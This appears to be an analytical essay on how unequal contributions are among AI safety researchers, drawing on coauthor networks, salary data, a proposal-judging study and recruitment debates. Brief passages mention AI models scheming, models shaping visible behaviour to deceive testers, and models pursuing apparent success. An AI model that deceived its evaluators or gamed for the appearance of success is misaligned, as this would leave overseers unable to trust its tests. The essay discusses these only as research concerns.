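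There are more than 13,000 pure and mixed safety authors, far more than the number of people who work full time on AI safety. Excluding occasional contributors would lower the share of authors with a single paper, perhaps by a lot, so the exponent for full-time safety researchers may be quite different from 2.7.

### Links between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller mainly studied who connects the safety and ethics communities. In their abstract, they write that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two. In their detailed results, they report a similar concentration among authors. Among the 4,564 people with at least two papers, they found the shortest chain of coauthors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 228 people, appeared on 88% of these chains, and the best-connected 1% appeared on 58%.

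Most of this concentration would exist in any similar network. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still appeared on 86% of the chains. When they kept each author's number of links but chose the partners at random, the top 5% appeared on 77%. A few people with very many coauthors will lie on most chains between any two groups, even if they have no special talent for bringing the groups together.

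Roytburg and Miller then deleted the best-connected authors to see how much the network depended on them.

| Authors deleted | Share of collaborations that stay within one community |
|---|---|
| None | 83.1% |
| 100 | 85.8% |
| 200 | 89.7% |
| 300 | 90.5% |
| 400 | 90.7% |

Removing the top 400 authors, about 9% of the network, cut links between the communities from 17% of all collaborations to 9%. Most of the drop came from the first 200. This is a substantial effect, but Roytburg and Miller go further, calling the connections extremely fragile and saying that the losses "far outpace" those in the randomised networks. Their own figures don't support that: after they deleted 200 authors, the share of chains that passed through the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 in the one with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with random partners.

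Deleting someone from a network also differs from losing a colleague, because the deleted author's coauthors stay where they are and form no new links, whereas outsiders moved into biomedical fields when a star died. Authors with the most links often lead large groups or join many projects, and their number of coauthors is a poor measure of how good their ideas are.

### Work that conference papers leave out

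Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints partly to avoid counting papers twice, since authors often post a paper online and then submit it to a conference. They acknowledge that their data also leave out company reports, journals and influential work from before 2020. These omissions matter more in AI safety than in most sciences, because the field publishes much of its work outside the sources they counted.

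According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, some researchers publish mainly, or at least first, on LessWrong, a community forum, or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the research organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual conferences. They tended to say they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy.

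Published counts of authors cover conferences much better than they cover forums, preprints or company reports. Forum posts would be easy to count by author, but they range from passing thoughts to the equivalent of long papers. The Alignment Forum also admits people whom existing members trust, so its list of authors partly reflects who knows whom. Some company reports name hundreds of contributors, and others name only the company.

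Adding this work could make the distribution either more or less unequal. Suppose that ten people write ten conference papers each, and ten others write ten equally good forum posts each. In conference data, the first group would account for all of the output, though it produced only half. But if the same ten people had written both the papers and the posts, conference data would miss half of their work and understate their lead over everyone else. One reason to suspect some overlap is that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers claiming that AI systems scheme against their users, according to a paper on the subject quoted by Transformer.

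Safety researchers inside AI companies may do a lot of work that they cannot publish. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind tightened their publication rules from around 2022. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this review process influenced which projects people took on. Two equally productive researchers could therefore have very different publication records because one works at a company and the other at a university.

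Papers also leave out most of the help people give one another. A mentor in MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced ones, might suggest the question that makes a student's project succeed and be listed as one of several authors, or not at all. Such help can matter a great deal to colleagues, as it did among the immunologists Oettl studied. Oettl could count acknowledgments, but a lunch conversation at a safety organisation leaves no similar record.

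Founding an organisation or persuading others to join the field can have even larger effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and many prominent safety researchers say his writings, including a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction, helped bring them into the field. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which started the project that became METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. A count of conference papers from 2020 to 2025 leaves out these writings and organisations.

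## What AI researchers say and employers pay

Publication records leave out much of the work in AI safety, so a funder may prefer to ask researchers how much better their best colleagues are, or to look at what employers pay researchers. Most evidence of both kinds comes from companies that build advanced AI, and the two seem to conflict. One prominent forecast assumes that the best researcher in a thousand is about four times as good as the median researcher at choosing experiments, but the best-paid researchers earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues.

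### Estimates of research taste

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a model that forecasts when AI systems will be able to do AI research without people. Its developers define research taste as skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The model multiplies taste by a measure of how many experiments a company can run, so a team with twice the taste gets twice as much from the same experiments. The developers assume that taste is lognormal and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher.

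These two assumptions determine σ. The 99.9th percentile lies 3.09 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve of logarithms, so

σ = ln(3.7) / 3.09 ≈ 0.42

The 1% of researchers with the best taste then have about 3% of the total, according to the top-share formula. The table compares this taste distribution with two derived from citations, assuming all three are lognormal.

| Quantity | σ | Person at the 99.9th percentile, as a multiple of the median | Share of the top 1% |
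|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste in the AI Futures Model | 0.42 | 3.7 | 3% |
| Q, the personal factor in physicists' citations per paper | 0.46 | 4 | 3% |
| Total citations in the natural and medical sciences, 2015 | 1.5 | About 100 | 21% |

Taste, as estimated by forecasters, varies by nearly the same amount as Q, which was estimated from physicists' careers. That may be a coincidence, but both describe how much someone gets out of a project and leave out how many projects they complete. Total citations also depend on the number of papers, the number of coauthors and reputation. Citations can therefore be very unequal even if taste varies only modestly, as long as most of the inequality comes from those other factors.

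The forecasters have little evidence for their assumptions. They write that only some of the model's parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. For taste, they had survey answers from 12 people, which they used to check the shape of the distribution. If taste is lognormal, the proportional improvement per standard deviation should be the same from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. The median ratio of the two improvements was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000 and 0.95 if the best of 100, both close to the expected ratio of 1.

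However, this check doesn't support the figure of 3.7, because a ratio of 1 is equally compatible with a top researcher who is twice as good as the median and one who is 50 times as good. One of the developers warned against putting much weight on such a small survey. The answers were also opinions about colleagues, and respondents may have credited superb taste for successes that came from luck or a large computing budget.

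In an earlier survey, reported in *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everybody at their company were as good as the best person there, compared with everybody being as good as the median person. The median answer was 6.25 times faster, including a factor of 3.25 from choosing better experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed a factor of four before they saw the answers.

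They concluded that research taste appears to be heavy-tailed. But if the best of 100 or 1,000 researchers has 3.25 times the median taste, the top 1% again have only about 3% of the total. The full factor of 6.25, which includes engineering skill, raises their share to 4–6%.

Differences should be wider among people who have not passed a company's interviews. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading AI company has at least three times the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times.

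### Leaders who choose for others

The AI Futures Model treats a company's research taste as the average of its researchers' taste. One reader objected that the best few must contribute more than an average reflects, because they set directions for everyone else. The developers replied that they had meant to replace the average with something better but had run out of time.

Suppose a company has 300 researchers, all with median taste except one, who has 3.7 times as much. If everyone chooses their own experiments, replacing the best researcher with a median one slows the company's research by less than 1%. If the best researcher also chooses experiments for 30 colleagues, the same replacement slows it by 22%.

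The objection is therefore serious, but much of the extra value comes from the position. If the company can find a successor with 3.4 times the median taste, it loses only about 2%. It would lose much more only if the successor were much worse, either because nobody nearly as good exists or because the company misjudges the candidates.

### Why high pay need not mean high skill

Kokotajlo and Lifland cite salary differences as one reason to believe that researchers' taste varies a lot. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains why salaries are weak evidence for this. It roughly estimates that a postdoctoral researcher earns around $50,000 a year, most researchers at leading companies earn about $1 million, and superstars earn over $30 million, with the last figure drawn from news reports.

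Epoch AI's main explanation is Rosen's superstar effect. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, which runs on a handful of models, so a slight improvement to one of them reaches a huge market. Companies also can't easily make up for lower quality by hiring more people, because their computing power limits how many experiments they can run.

For example, suppose a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they all find the same two insights. The superstar is only 1.5 times as good, but no one else can supply the third insight. If that insight is worth $30 million, the company could sensibly pay up to that much for it.

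The example assumes that very good researchers all miss the same insight. If each of them found two of the three insights at random, a pair would find 2.7 of them on average and a group of three would find 2.9, so a small team could nearly replace the superstar. Which version is closer to the truth depends on how differently good researchers think, and salaries don't measure that. Epoch AI also notes that a superstar is worth less to a company that already has several.

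Pay should also rise with the budget a researcher controls. Suppose one candidate would get 3% more out of a computing budget than another. That is worth about $30 million at a company with $1 billion to spend on experiments, but $30,000 at a safety nonprofit with $1 million. Recruiters reason similarly, according to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里。* (宁, 2026), a column on a Chinese business site. Training a leading model can cost over $100 million, so even a small saving can cover a very large salary.

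Companies pay top researchers partly for knowledge that has little to do with taste, such as the results of expensive experiments that rivals have not run. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese news report, says that companies are buying "recipes", such as how large to make a model and how to mix its training data. One recruiter estimated that about 200 people in China could lead a large pre-training effort, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Few companies have enough chips for anyone to gain that experience, so the shortage partly reflects who had access to them.

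Competition raises pay further. Epoch AI points out that companies racing for a prize worth trillions of dollars a year will pay a lot for a slightly better chance of winning, possibly far more than the improvement is worth to society. 宁 argues that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person. If so, a researcher's pay could collapse when the bottleneck in AI development moves elsewhere, even if the researcher is as good as ever. Many superstars also manage teams, so part of their pay is for management.

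A safety organisation that publishes its results has much less use for a rival's secrets, and no reason to pay to keep a good researcher from joining another safety organisation. It still has to compete with AI companies' salaries, but those salaries are a poor guide to how much more the researcher would contribute to safety than others would.

### Pay in late 2026

The most famous figure, a signing bonus of up to $100 million, is disputed. Reports circulated in July 2025 that Meta was offering leading researchers bonuses of this size. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and an Anthropic co-founder, Ben Mann, both reportedly confirmed that Meta was making large offers. Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the number combined several kinds of payment.

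Company accounts are more reliable but less detailed. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts the cost at $107,000 per worker per month, or about $1.3 million a year. This average includes staff who do no research, and it could come from very different distributions of cost across workers. The figures imply about 5,300 workers, and if 50 of them cost $30 million a year each, the rest would still average about $1 million.

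Accounts of top pay in China differ by a factor of five. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports annual packages of up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) for elite specialists. 华尔街见闻 reports that a few people at each company get over 100 million yuan, while ordinary researchers get 2 to 3 million. The best-paid therefore earn about eight or about 40 times as much as an ordinary researcher, depending on which figure for top pay is right.

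Pay has also changed much faster than skill could. 华尔街见闻 describes a researcher whose salary rose from 1 million to 3 million yuan after moving to a large technology company. Doctoral interns, who earned an average of 10,000 yuan a month two years earlier, can now earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day on the most sought-after teams. Changing employers doesn't triple a researcher's skill, so either the old employer was paying far too little or the new one had a more valuable use for the same skill.

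### Agreement about research proposals

A funder can act on differences in taste only if someone can recognise good research before the results arrive. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether experienced AI safety researchers agree about which proposals are better. The work was part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship.

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged them. Each proposal went to four of the researchers, who scored it from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, so that people could not agree because one had persuaded the other.

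| Judgments | Agreement with researchers in the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident, before discussion | 59% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |
| Final set of 92 comparisons | 77% |

The first judgments were barely better than chance, which would produce 50% agreement. Discussion helped only where researchers ended up strongly confident. Even the 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, so the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

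For the final set, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 of the 9,045 possible pairs, and one researcher supplied about 40% of the preferences. In many cases no researcher in the other pair had scored both proposals, so they took the two scores from separately chosen people. Agreement was 83% among the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Experts can evidently agree when the difference is clear to one of them, but funders often have to choose between proposals when it isn't.

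### How AI models scored

Baig and colleagues built the final set to test whether AI models could make the same judgments. The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, up from 48% when it had less time to reason. The lowest score was about 41%, and with so few comparisons, none of the other 18 models was clearly better than chance.

Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Judging from its overall score, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. The models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they, like the researchers, had been told to judge the idea itself. Hiding the question raised the average score of five models on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

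It is not quite fair to compare the models' scores with the researchers' 77%, because the researchers had talked to a partner and the models had not. When two proposals answered different questions, researchers who were strongly confident and had scored them two points apart agreed with the other pair of researchers 59% of the time before discussion and 79% afterward. The 59% figure is close to Fable 5's overall score, though it covers a different set of comparisons.

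### What low agreement can mean

Low agreement could mean that the judges were poor or that the proposals were about equally good. Suppose each judge's score is the proposal's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. Two judges comparing a random pair of proposals will then prefer the same one with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Here ρ is the correlation between the two judges' scores, which equals the variance of true quality divided by the total variance of a judge's scores. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3, the judges agree 53% of the time. If the standard deviation of true quality rises to 2 and the errors stay the same size, they agree 80% of the time.

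The proposals in the study probably varied little in quality. A single model wrote them all, and Baig and colleagues kept only three of the 80 candidates for each question. Of the researchers' scores, 72% were 2 or 3, and only 2% were 5, the level of an experienced full-time researcher. A real pile of applications would include ideas that any competent judge would reject.

Agreement was also near 50% in a side test in which researchers compared the model's proposals with human proposals that had been reworded to hide their style. Each kind won about half the time. Baig and colleagues think the reviewers needed more time and a discussion.

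In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also picked the two proposals they thought best from 40 generated by an earlier system, and entered them in a real selection round without revealing that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74, and the other came last. Two proposals are far too few to measure anyone's judgment, but the result counts somewhat against the idea that experts see the same merits in a proposal.

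Some of the disagreement in the main study would probably disappear with more care. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal before the discussion. According to an AI model's classification of 129 disagreements, 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, 6% because the text confused both researchers, and 9% because one of them didn't know about earlier work.

Other disagreements would be harder to remove. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. One would expect such disagreements in a preparadigmatic field, though the NeurIPS committees also often disagreed in the more established field of machine learning.

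The judges could agree and still be wrong. Nobody carried out the 135 projects to see which were useful, and all ten researchers came through two organisations, MATS and Constellation, so they may share mistaken assumptions. A researcher who disagrees with the others may have noticed something important.

Judging a person should be easier than judging one short proposal, because a funder can look at many pieces of their work. If taste varies as little as the AI Futures Model assumes, two randomly chosen researchers typically differ in taste by a factor of only about 1.5, which would be hard to detect from a single page. Over 20 proposals, misreadings and lucky ideas would largely average out. But a judge who undervalues a whole approach will undervalue all 20 proposals from someone who uses it, and only judges with different views could correct that.

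## Whether the findings carry over to AI safety

A commenter on *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay that tries to quantify the difficulty of alignment, argues that because publications and citations are heavy-tailed, giving more support to the top people in alignment would have an outsized effect on progress. But the citation data come from fields such as physics and medicine. Nobody has measured how much researchers differ in their effect on the risk from AI, so the argument depends on how closely AI safety resembles those fields.

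### Early entrants and outreach

Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, used to think that the people who worried about AI early had foreseen its progress better than academic experts through luck. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he writes that he now credits their skill, and that skill is also why a few people have most of the impact. He has lost interest in recruiting large numbers of people in the hope that something good comes of it, and aims his outreach at "the very best people". He adds that the best thinkers in AI safety are still disproportionately those who joined very early. He thinks people who need a softened message, or need to see others join first, can seldom think clearly about the subject.

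A recruiter who followed Ngo's advice would have passed over Ngo himself. He writes that he needed a lot of social proof before he joined, and that he improved through lucky exposure to world-class people, including a close view of the 2023 OpenAI board crisis.

Even if early entrants are better on average, knowing this doesn't help a recruiter much. Suppose that 10% of the first 50 people in a field are excellent, compared with 2% of the next 1,000. The early entrants are five times as likely to be excellent, but 20 of the 25 excellent people joined later. Recruiters today are also choosing among people who have not joined yet, none of whom can be early entrants.

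Some replies to Ngo question whether joining early showed skill. One person reports that about a dozen people who attended the same college between 2017 and 2020 now work full time in AI safety, far more than from other colleges at that university. They probably influenced one another rather than each working out the danger alone. A second person began to worry about an AI takeover after reading a Vernor Vinge novel in 1994, but assumed that plenty of smarter people would work on the problem and went into cryptography. The two cases suggest that when people join depends a lot on their friends and on their guesses about what others will do. They are weaker evidence of how good people became after joining.

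Another reply accepts that a few people produce most of the progress but argues that finding them takes substantial resources and is prone to error. If accurate explanations of the problem don't circulate widely, even very good people may never come across them. The writer had run about eight retreats for around 60 people in 2022 and 2023, and got to know at least half of them well enough to judge their understanding. Only two had a firm grasp of the main ideas. That supports Ngo's view that such people are rare, but the writer found those two by meeting dozens of others.

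Ngo also wonders whether the people who joined after about 2015 could have founded the field. He grants that founding a field takes somewhat different skills from advancing one. He weakens his own case by suggesting that founders may seem brilliant because nobody else is as good at using the framework they built. If so, they might have no special advantage at replacing that framework.

### Physicists and Olympiad medallists

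Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice tries to find a way to make an AI reveal what it knows even when its sensors are misleading. After a few months, she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge the answer. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not his problem is the one that matters.

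Wentworth blames recruitment through student clubs, which attract fairly typical science undergraduates. He thinks progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a "physics postdoc", but not the qualification itself, and he has only an undergraduate degree. In the later discussion, he emphasized knowing a lot of applied mathematics more than raw intelligence, because people usually start on a hard problem by borrowing a tool that worked on a similar one.

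Wentworth's main evidence is that people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, could see ways to attack the hard problems. But they had chosen to attend a theory conference, and Wentworth himself judged their progress. One reviewer of the post says Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of people in the MATS programme, and that much of what he criticises is a sensible preference for problems on which progress is possible.

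Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety and founded the ML4Good training camps, replied that recruiting for sheer talent had already failed. About two years earlier, he had organised a symposium on corrigibility, the problem of making AI systems accept correction. He aimed it at medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students of the École normale supérieure, one of France's most selective universities. He says the people who succeeded in AI safety in the long run were motivated, careful thinkers who had read Yudkowsky's essays and were willing to share their work online, rather than the top students.

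This is useful experience, but Segerie gives no numbers, and motivated people will always be overrepresented among those who stay in a field. He also didn't test Wentworth's proposal, since most Olympiad medallists have not yet had years of technical study. Segerie expected the objection that they were too young, but still thought his experience was much better evidence than Wentworth's speculation. A colleague pointed out that their organisations had never tried to recruit PhD students. Segerie acknowledges that his example of an established scientist is only one person, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who worked at OpenAI and, in Segerie's opinion, mostly applied techniques he already knew.

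### Success in fields with fast feedback

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that a brilliant record in another field counts for much in alignment. He explains why in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, published by his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argues that "geniuses" from fields where it soon becomes clear whether a result is good may do worse without that quick feedback. They also chose fields where their talent would be easy to see, which may not have been where the world most needed it. And they probably lack the ability he considers essential, noticing fatal problems before anyone points them out, because few people have it. He concludes that paying them $5 million each would not produce great alignment research, partly because neither they nor their funders could tell good work from bad.

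The point about feedback is plausible. People can check both olympiad solutions and mathematical proofs, so medals could predict success in mathematics without predicting it in a field where checking is much harder. But even a weak predictor can be useful. Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people, especially those in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading, are more likely to make an important contribution than someone picked at random.

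His own test of ability is harder to defend. He writes that a core alignment researcher is someone who could have written his list without prompting, and he takes it as a bad sign that nobody else did. But people who agreed with him may have left him to write it, and people who disagreed had no reason to. The test would mostly find people who think as he does.

### Whether alignment is still preparadigmatic

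Wentworth had hoped that alignment would develop a paradigm and then progress much faster. He now calls that hope "basically dead". He thinks the field has partly formed a paradigm, but around the wrong problems. Ngo is less pessimistic and says Paul Christiano, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and a few others created a "half-paradigm" of experimental work on machine learning. Its results have not been impressive enough to displace the older theoretical approach, and he thinks the task now is to combine the two.

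Defenders of the experimental work reply that it already does what a science should. One of ILIAD's organisers, though a supporter of theory, objected to Wentworth's blanket dismissal and praised methods for finding meaningful patterns inside real models. Another researcher, who also disagrees with much of the mainstream, thinks critics should prove their point by doing something better, since testing an idea on a concrete case is a good way to find out that it is wrong. Segerie thinks "alignment" is a confused idea and the field should focus on managing risk with several imperfect layers of protection, as other industries do, an approach that could work without one agreed theory.

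Kuhn described how early students of electricity disagreed about which facts mattered, and people in AI safety have similar disagreements. Yudkowsky's list includes the claim that no known method makes an AI care about things in the world rather than about the data it receives. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* prompted an argument about whether a conversation with Claude was evidence against this claim. A commenter replied that nobody knows whether the preference Claude expressed was about the world or only about its own inputs, and that current models' habit of pursuing apparent success suggests Yudkowsky is right. In the discussion of *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, another commenter complained that pessimists count an AI that is hard to steer as confirmation of their theory, but don't change their minds when the cause turns out to be easy to fix.

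Safety work on current models looks fairly mature to the people doing it, who share methods and have a steady supply of problems to solve. AI safety as a whole still looks preparadigmatic, because its main schools disagree about whether solving those problems reduces the danger. A strong research record should therefore be informative to people who accept the assumptions behind the work, but much less so to everyone else.

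### Six conditions

A finding about other sciences should carry over to AI safety if its causes are also present there. The table gives rough judgements for experiments on current models and for theory, such as the mathematics of idealised agents.

| Condition | Finding that depends on it | Experiments on current models | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations track reduced risk | A few people account for much of the impact | Weakly | Hardly at all |
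| Feedback reveals skill | Long records can separate skill from luck | Yes for current models, unclear for future ones | Slowly, if at all |
| The same abilities matter | Early success predicts later success | Mostly | Partly |
| Everyone can use one person's result | Slightly better work can be worth much more | Yes, if it is published and companies adopt it | Only if others understand it |
| Collaborators depend on stars | Coauthors produce less after a star dies | Probably, often for access as well as ideas | Probably more |
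| Leaders can block rivals | Outsiders move in after a star dies | Partly, through control of models and money | Partly, through money |

### Citations and harm

Researchers usually cite an experiment on a current model because they found it relevant, which doesn't mean that it made a catastrophe less likely. A better way to control a model, for example, may mainly make it a better product. Segerie's list of what had done most to reduce AI risk by late 2024 has four entries: a proposed Californian law, a short public statement on AI risk, safety commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul, and demonstrations of deceptive behaviour in models. Only the demonstrations would normally earn many citations. Other people would choose different entries, but few would list only papers.

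Citations are a worse guide to theoretical work, because theorists often publish on forums and some useful work produces nothing to cite. In Wentworth's story, Alice learns exactly why a problem is hard and then leaves the field without publishing a paper.

AI safety work can also do harm, which citation counts don't measure. Ngo writes that a lot depends on working out how not to make things worse, and that the field may have done great damage by contributing to the founding of the leading AI companies. The top person's share of the total makes little sense if some contributions are negative. Suppose one person's work is worth 50 units, another's does 40 units of damage, and eight others contribute one unit each. The total is 18 units, and the best person accounts for 278% of it. A funder in this example would gain almost as much by keeping the harmful person out as by finding the best one,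 and studies of productive scientists are little help in identifying harmful people.

### Feedback on skill

A researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests can soon test whether it does. Over dozens of experiments, colleagues can see whose ideas tend to work, so a long record should reveal skill with current models. That skill may not carry over to more capable models. MIRI's list includes the argument that an AI which understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive people. If that is right, a method could pass every behavioural test on today's models and still fail on more capable ones, and its inventor's reputation could be misleading for the same reason.

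In theory, a mathematician can check a proof but can't easily check whether its assumptions will fit AI systems that don't exist yet. Progress may also be invisible for years. One reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that Einstein needed about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to the special theory, and nearly gave up in the final week. A funder who asked after nine years would have seen no result on that question. (The example is a success, and many people who spend ten years on one idea presumably end with nothing.)

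Theorists also produce fewer results, so luck averages out less in their records. In the Q model of physicists' careers, lasting differences between people account for 82% of the variation in average results over 20 papers, but only 31% over two. If theorists produce two substantial results in a decade, most of the differences between their records would be luck, even if the model fitted alignment perfectly. Ngo thinks funders struggle to recognise good AI safety research even in hindsight, which is consistent with the low agreement among the researchers who judged proposals in *TASTE*.

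### Which abilities matter

Safety experiments on current models take much the same skills as other machine learning research, including programming, designing experiments and noticing when a result is too good to be true. A researcher's strong record in machine learning should therefore predict their output in this part of AI safety fairly well, though it doesn't establish whether they will choose problems that matter for safety.

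Theoretical work needs mathematical skill, but probably other traits too. The reader who brought up Einstein also listed creativity, independent judgement and a willingness to stay confused for years. Someone objected that this list came from looking only at successes, since plenty of obsessive people are obsessed with the wrong thing. Still, Wentworth and Segerie could both be right if the work does require several uncommon traits. If, for example, one candidate in ten has enough mathematical skill, one in ten has enough independence and one in ten can tolerate years without results, and these traits are unrelated, then only one in 1,000 has all three. Among candidates chosen for mathematical skill alone, one in 100 has all three, ten times the rate from choosing at random. But a symposium of 50 brilliant mathematicians would still have a 60% chance of including nobody suitable.

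Starting an organisation calls for different traits again. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field selects against people who tolerate risk, and that researchers tend to get more status, higher pay and better access to advisers than founders. It also notes that many successful founders, such as Marius Hobbhahn and METR's Beth Barnes, work in research-heavy roles. The skills may overlap, or talented founders may do research because the field rewards it. Either way, a search for the best researchers could miss people who would contribute most by founding an organisation that employs 50 others.

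### Results that everyone can use

The superstar effect should apply to published methods, datasets and software, which cost almost nothing to copy. The potential reach is unusually large in AI safety because a few companies build the most capable models, so a method they all adopted would cover most of the risk from those models. Even a very good method might achieve very little if none of them used it. Some methods also never leave the company that developed them.

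Theoretical ideas are just as easy to copy but harder to absorb. At the retreats, most of the people the host got to know well had not grasped the main ideas of alignment, which had been freely available online for years. Theorists who work alone also tend to invent their own terms, so others may not recognise a result they could use. The superstar effect requires an audience that can use the better product, and for some theoretical work that audience may be a few dozen people.

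### Dependence on stars

No study has measured what happens to colleagues when a leading AI safety researcher dies or leaves. In the life sciences, coauthors' output fell 5 to 8% after a star scientist died, apparently because they had lost a source of ideas. Most people in AI safety joined recently, so they may be more like the German doctoral students who lost their professors and suffered much more than established colleagues did.

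People who run experiments may depend on a leader for access to models as well as for ideas. According to David Krueger, quoted by Transformer, many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced models. But access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do. If a team could use a model only because of its leader, the team's output would fall when the leader left, even if the leader's ideas were ordinary. The company could prevent most of the loss by giving a successor the same access.

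Theory groups are smaller, and some have formed around one person's ideas. *aog's Shortform* gives the example of Davidad, a researcher who put forward a set of related proposals, including Safeguarded AI, and created opportunities for people who agreed with them to work on them. Those people might struggle to find another leader with the same programme. Yudkowsky says that as his health declined, he tried very hard to replace himself and failed. That could be because his abilities are extremely rare, or because he was looking for someone who shared nearly all his views.

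### Blocking rival approaches

AI safety has rival schools, so no leader can keep everyone else out. aog describes one cluster around MIRI and LessWrong that wants to pause or stop AI development, and another that works on practical safety techniques and includes METR, Anthropic and the research organisation Redwood. Each has its own employers and meeting places. A newcomer rejected by one cluster can often try the other, whereas a biologist may have nowhere else to go if a single school dominates their topic.

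Money and jobs are more concentrated than ideas. Ngo says the field's biggest funder is under political and ideological constraints, and that other donors lack networks they trust enough to distribute most of the available money. Companies can also favour an approach because it suits them. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who consults two safety thinkers, one whose views rule out racing to build advanced AI and one whose views could be stretched to permit it. The executive adopts a version of the second thinker's views as company policy. Anyone who wants a job there will then work on the second thinker's programme, even though nobody has argued against the first.

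A theorist who loses out in this way needs only a salary and somewhere to post the work, and a single sympathetic donor can provide both. But an experimenter with an unpopular idea may need access to an advanced model, and the companies that control such models may be the ones that rejected the idea.

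## What follows for choosing and supporting AI safety researchers

A few people may do most of the valuable work in AI safety, but funders have to choose whom to support before seeing that work. The gain from choosing carefully depends on how unequal researchers' output will be and on how well interviews, work samples or past records predict it.

### What a selection test can find

Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten grants, and the output they would produce with a grant follows a lognormal distribution with σ = 2. A funder who could predict each applicant's output perfectly would pick the best ten, who by the top-share formula would produce about 37% of what all 1,000 would produce if funded.

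A real funder has a test whose scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r with the logarithm of output. An applicant who scores one standard deviation above average on the test will, on average, be only r standard deviations above average in log output. One standard deviation of log output is 2 here, so each standard deviation on the test adds 2r to the forecast. The variation that the test misses is equally large at every score, so it raises everyone's expected output by the same factor and leaves the shares unchanged. Expected output is therefore lognormal with a σ of 2r, and the expected share of the ten applicants with the highest scores is

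Φ(2r − 2.33)

With r = 0.3, the ex ante σ is 0.6 and the ten selected applicants would produce 4% of total output. With r = 0.6, the ex ante σ is 1.2 and they would produce 13%. Ten applicants drawn at random would produce 1%.

| σ of output | Share of the true top ten | Share of ten chosen with r = 0.6 | Share of ten chosen with r = 0.3 | Grants needed with r = 0.3 to match ten with r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
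| 0.5 | 3.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 15 |
| 1 | 9% | 4% | 2% | 21 |
| 2 | 37% | 13% | 4% | 42 |

The last column shows what a better test is worth. If each grant costs $100,000 and σ is 2, a funder with the weaker test would have to spend another $3.2 million to match the output of a funder with the better one. Doubling r is therefore worth up to $3,200 per applicant, enough for a long interview and a paid work sample. If σ is 0.5, it is worth only about $500 per applicant. A funder who can't improve the test for the amount it is worth should fund more people instead.

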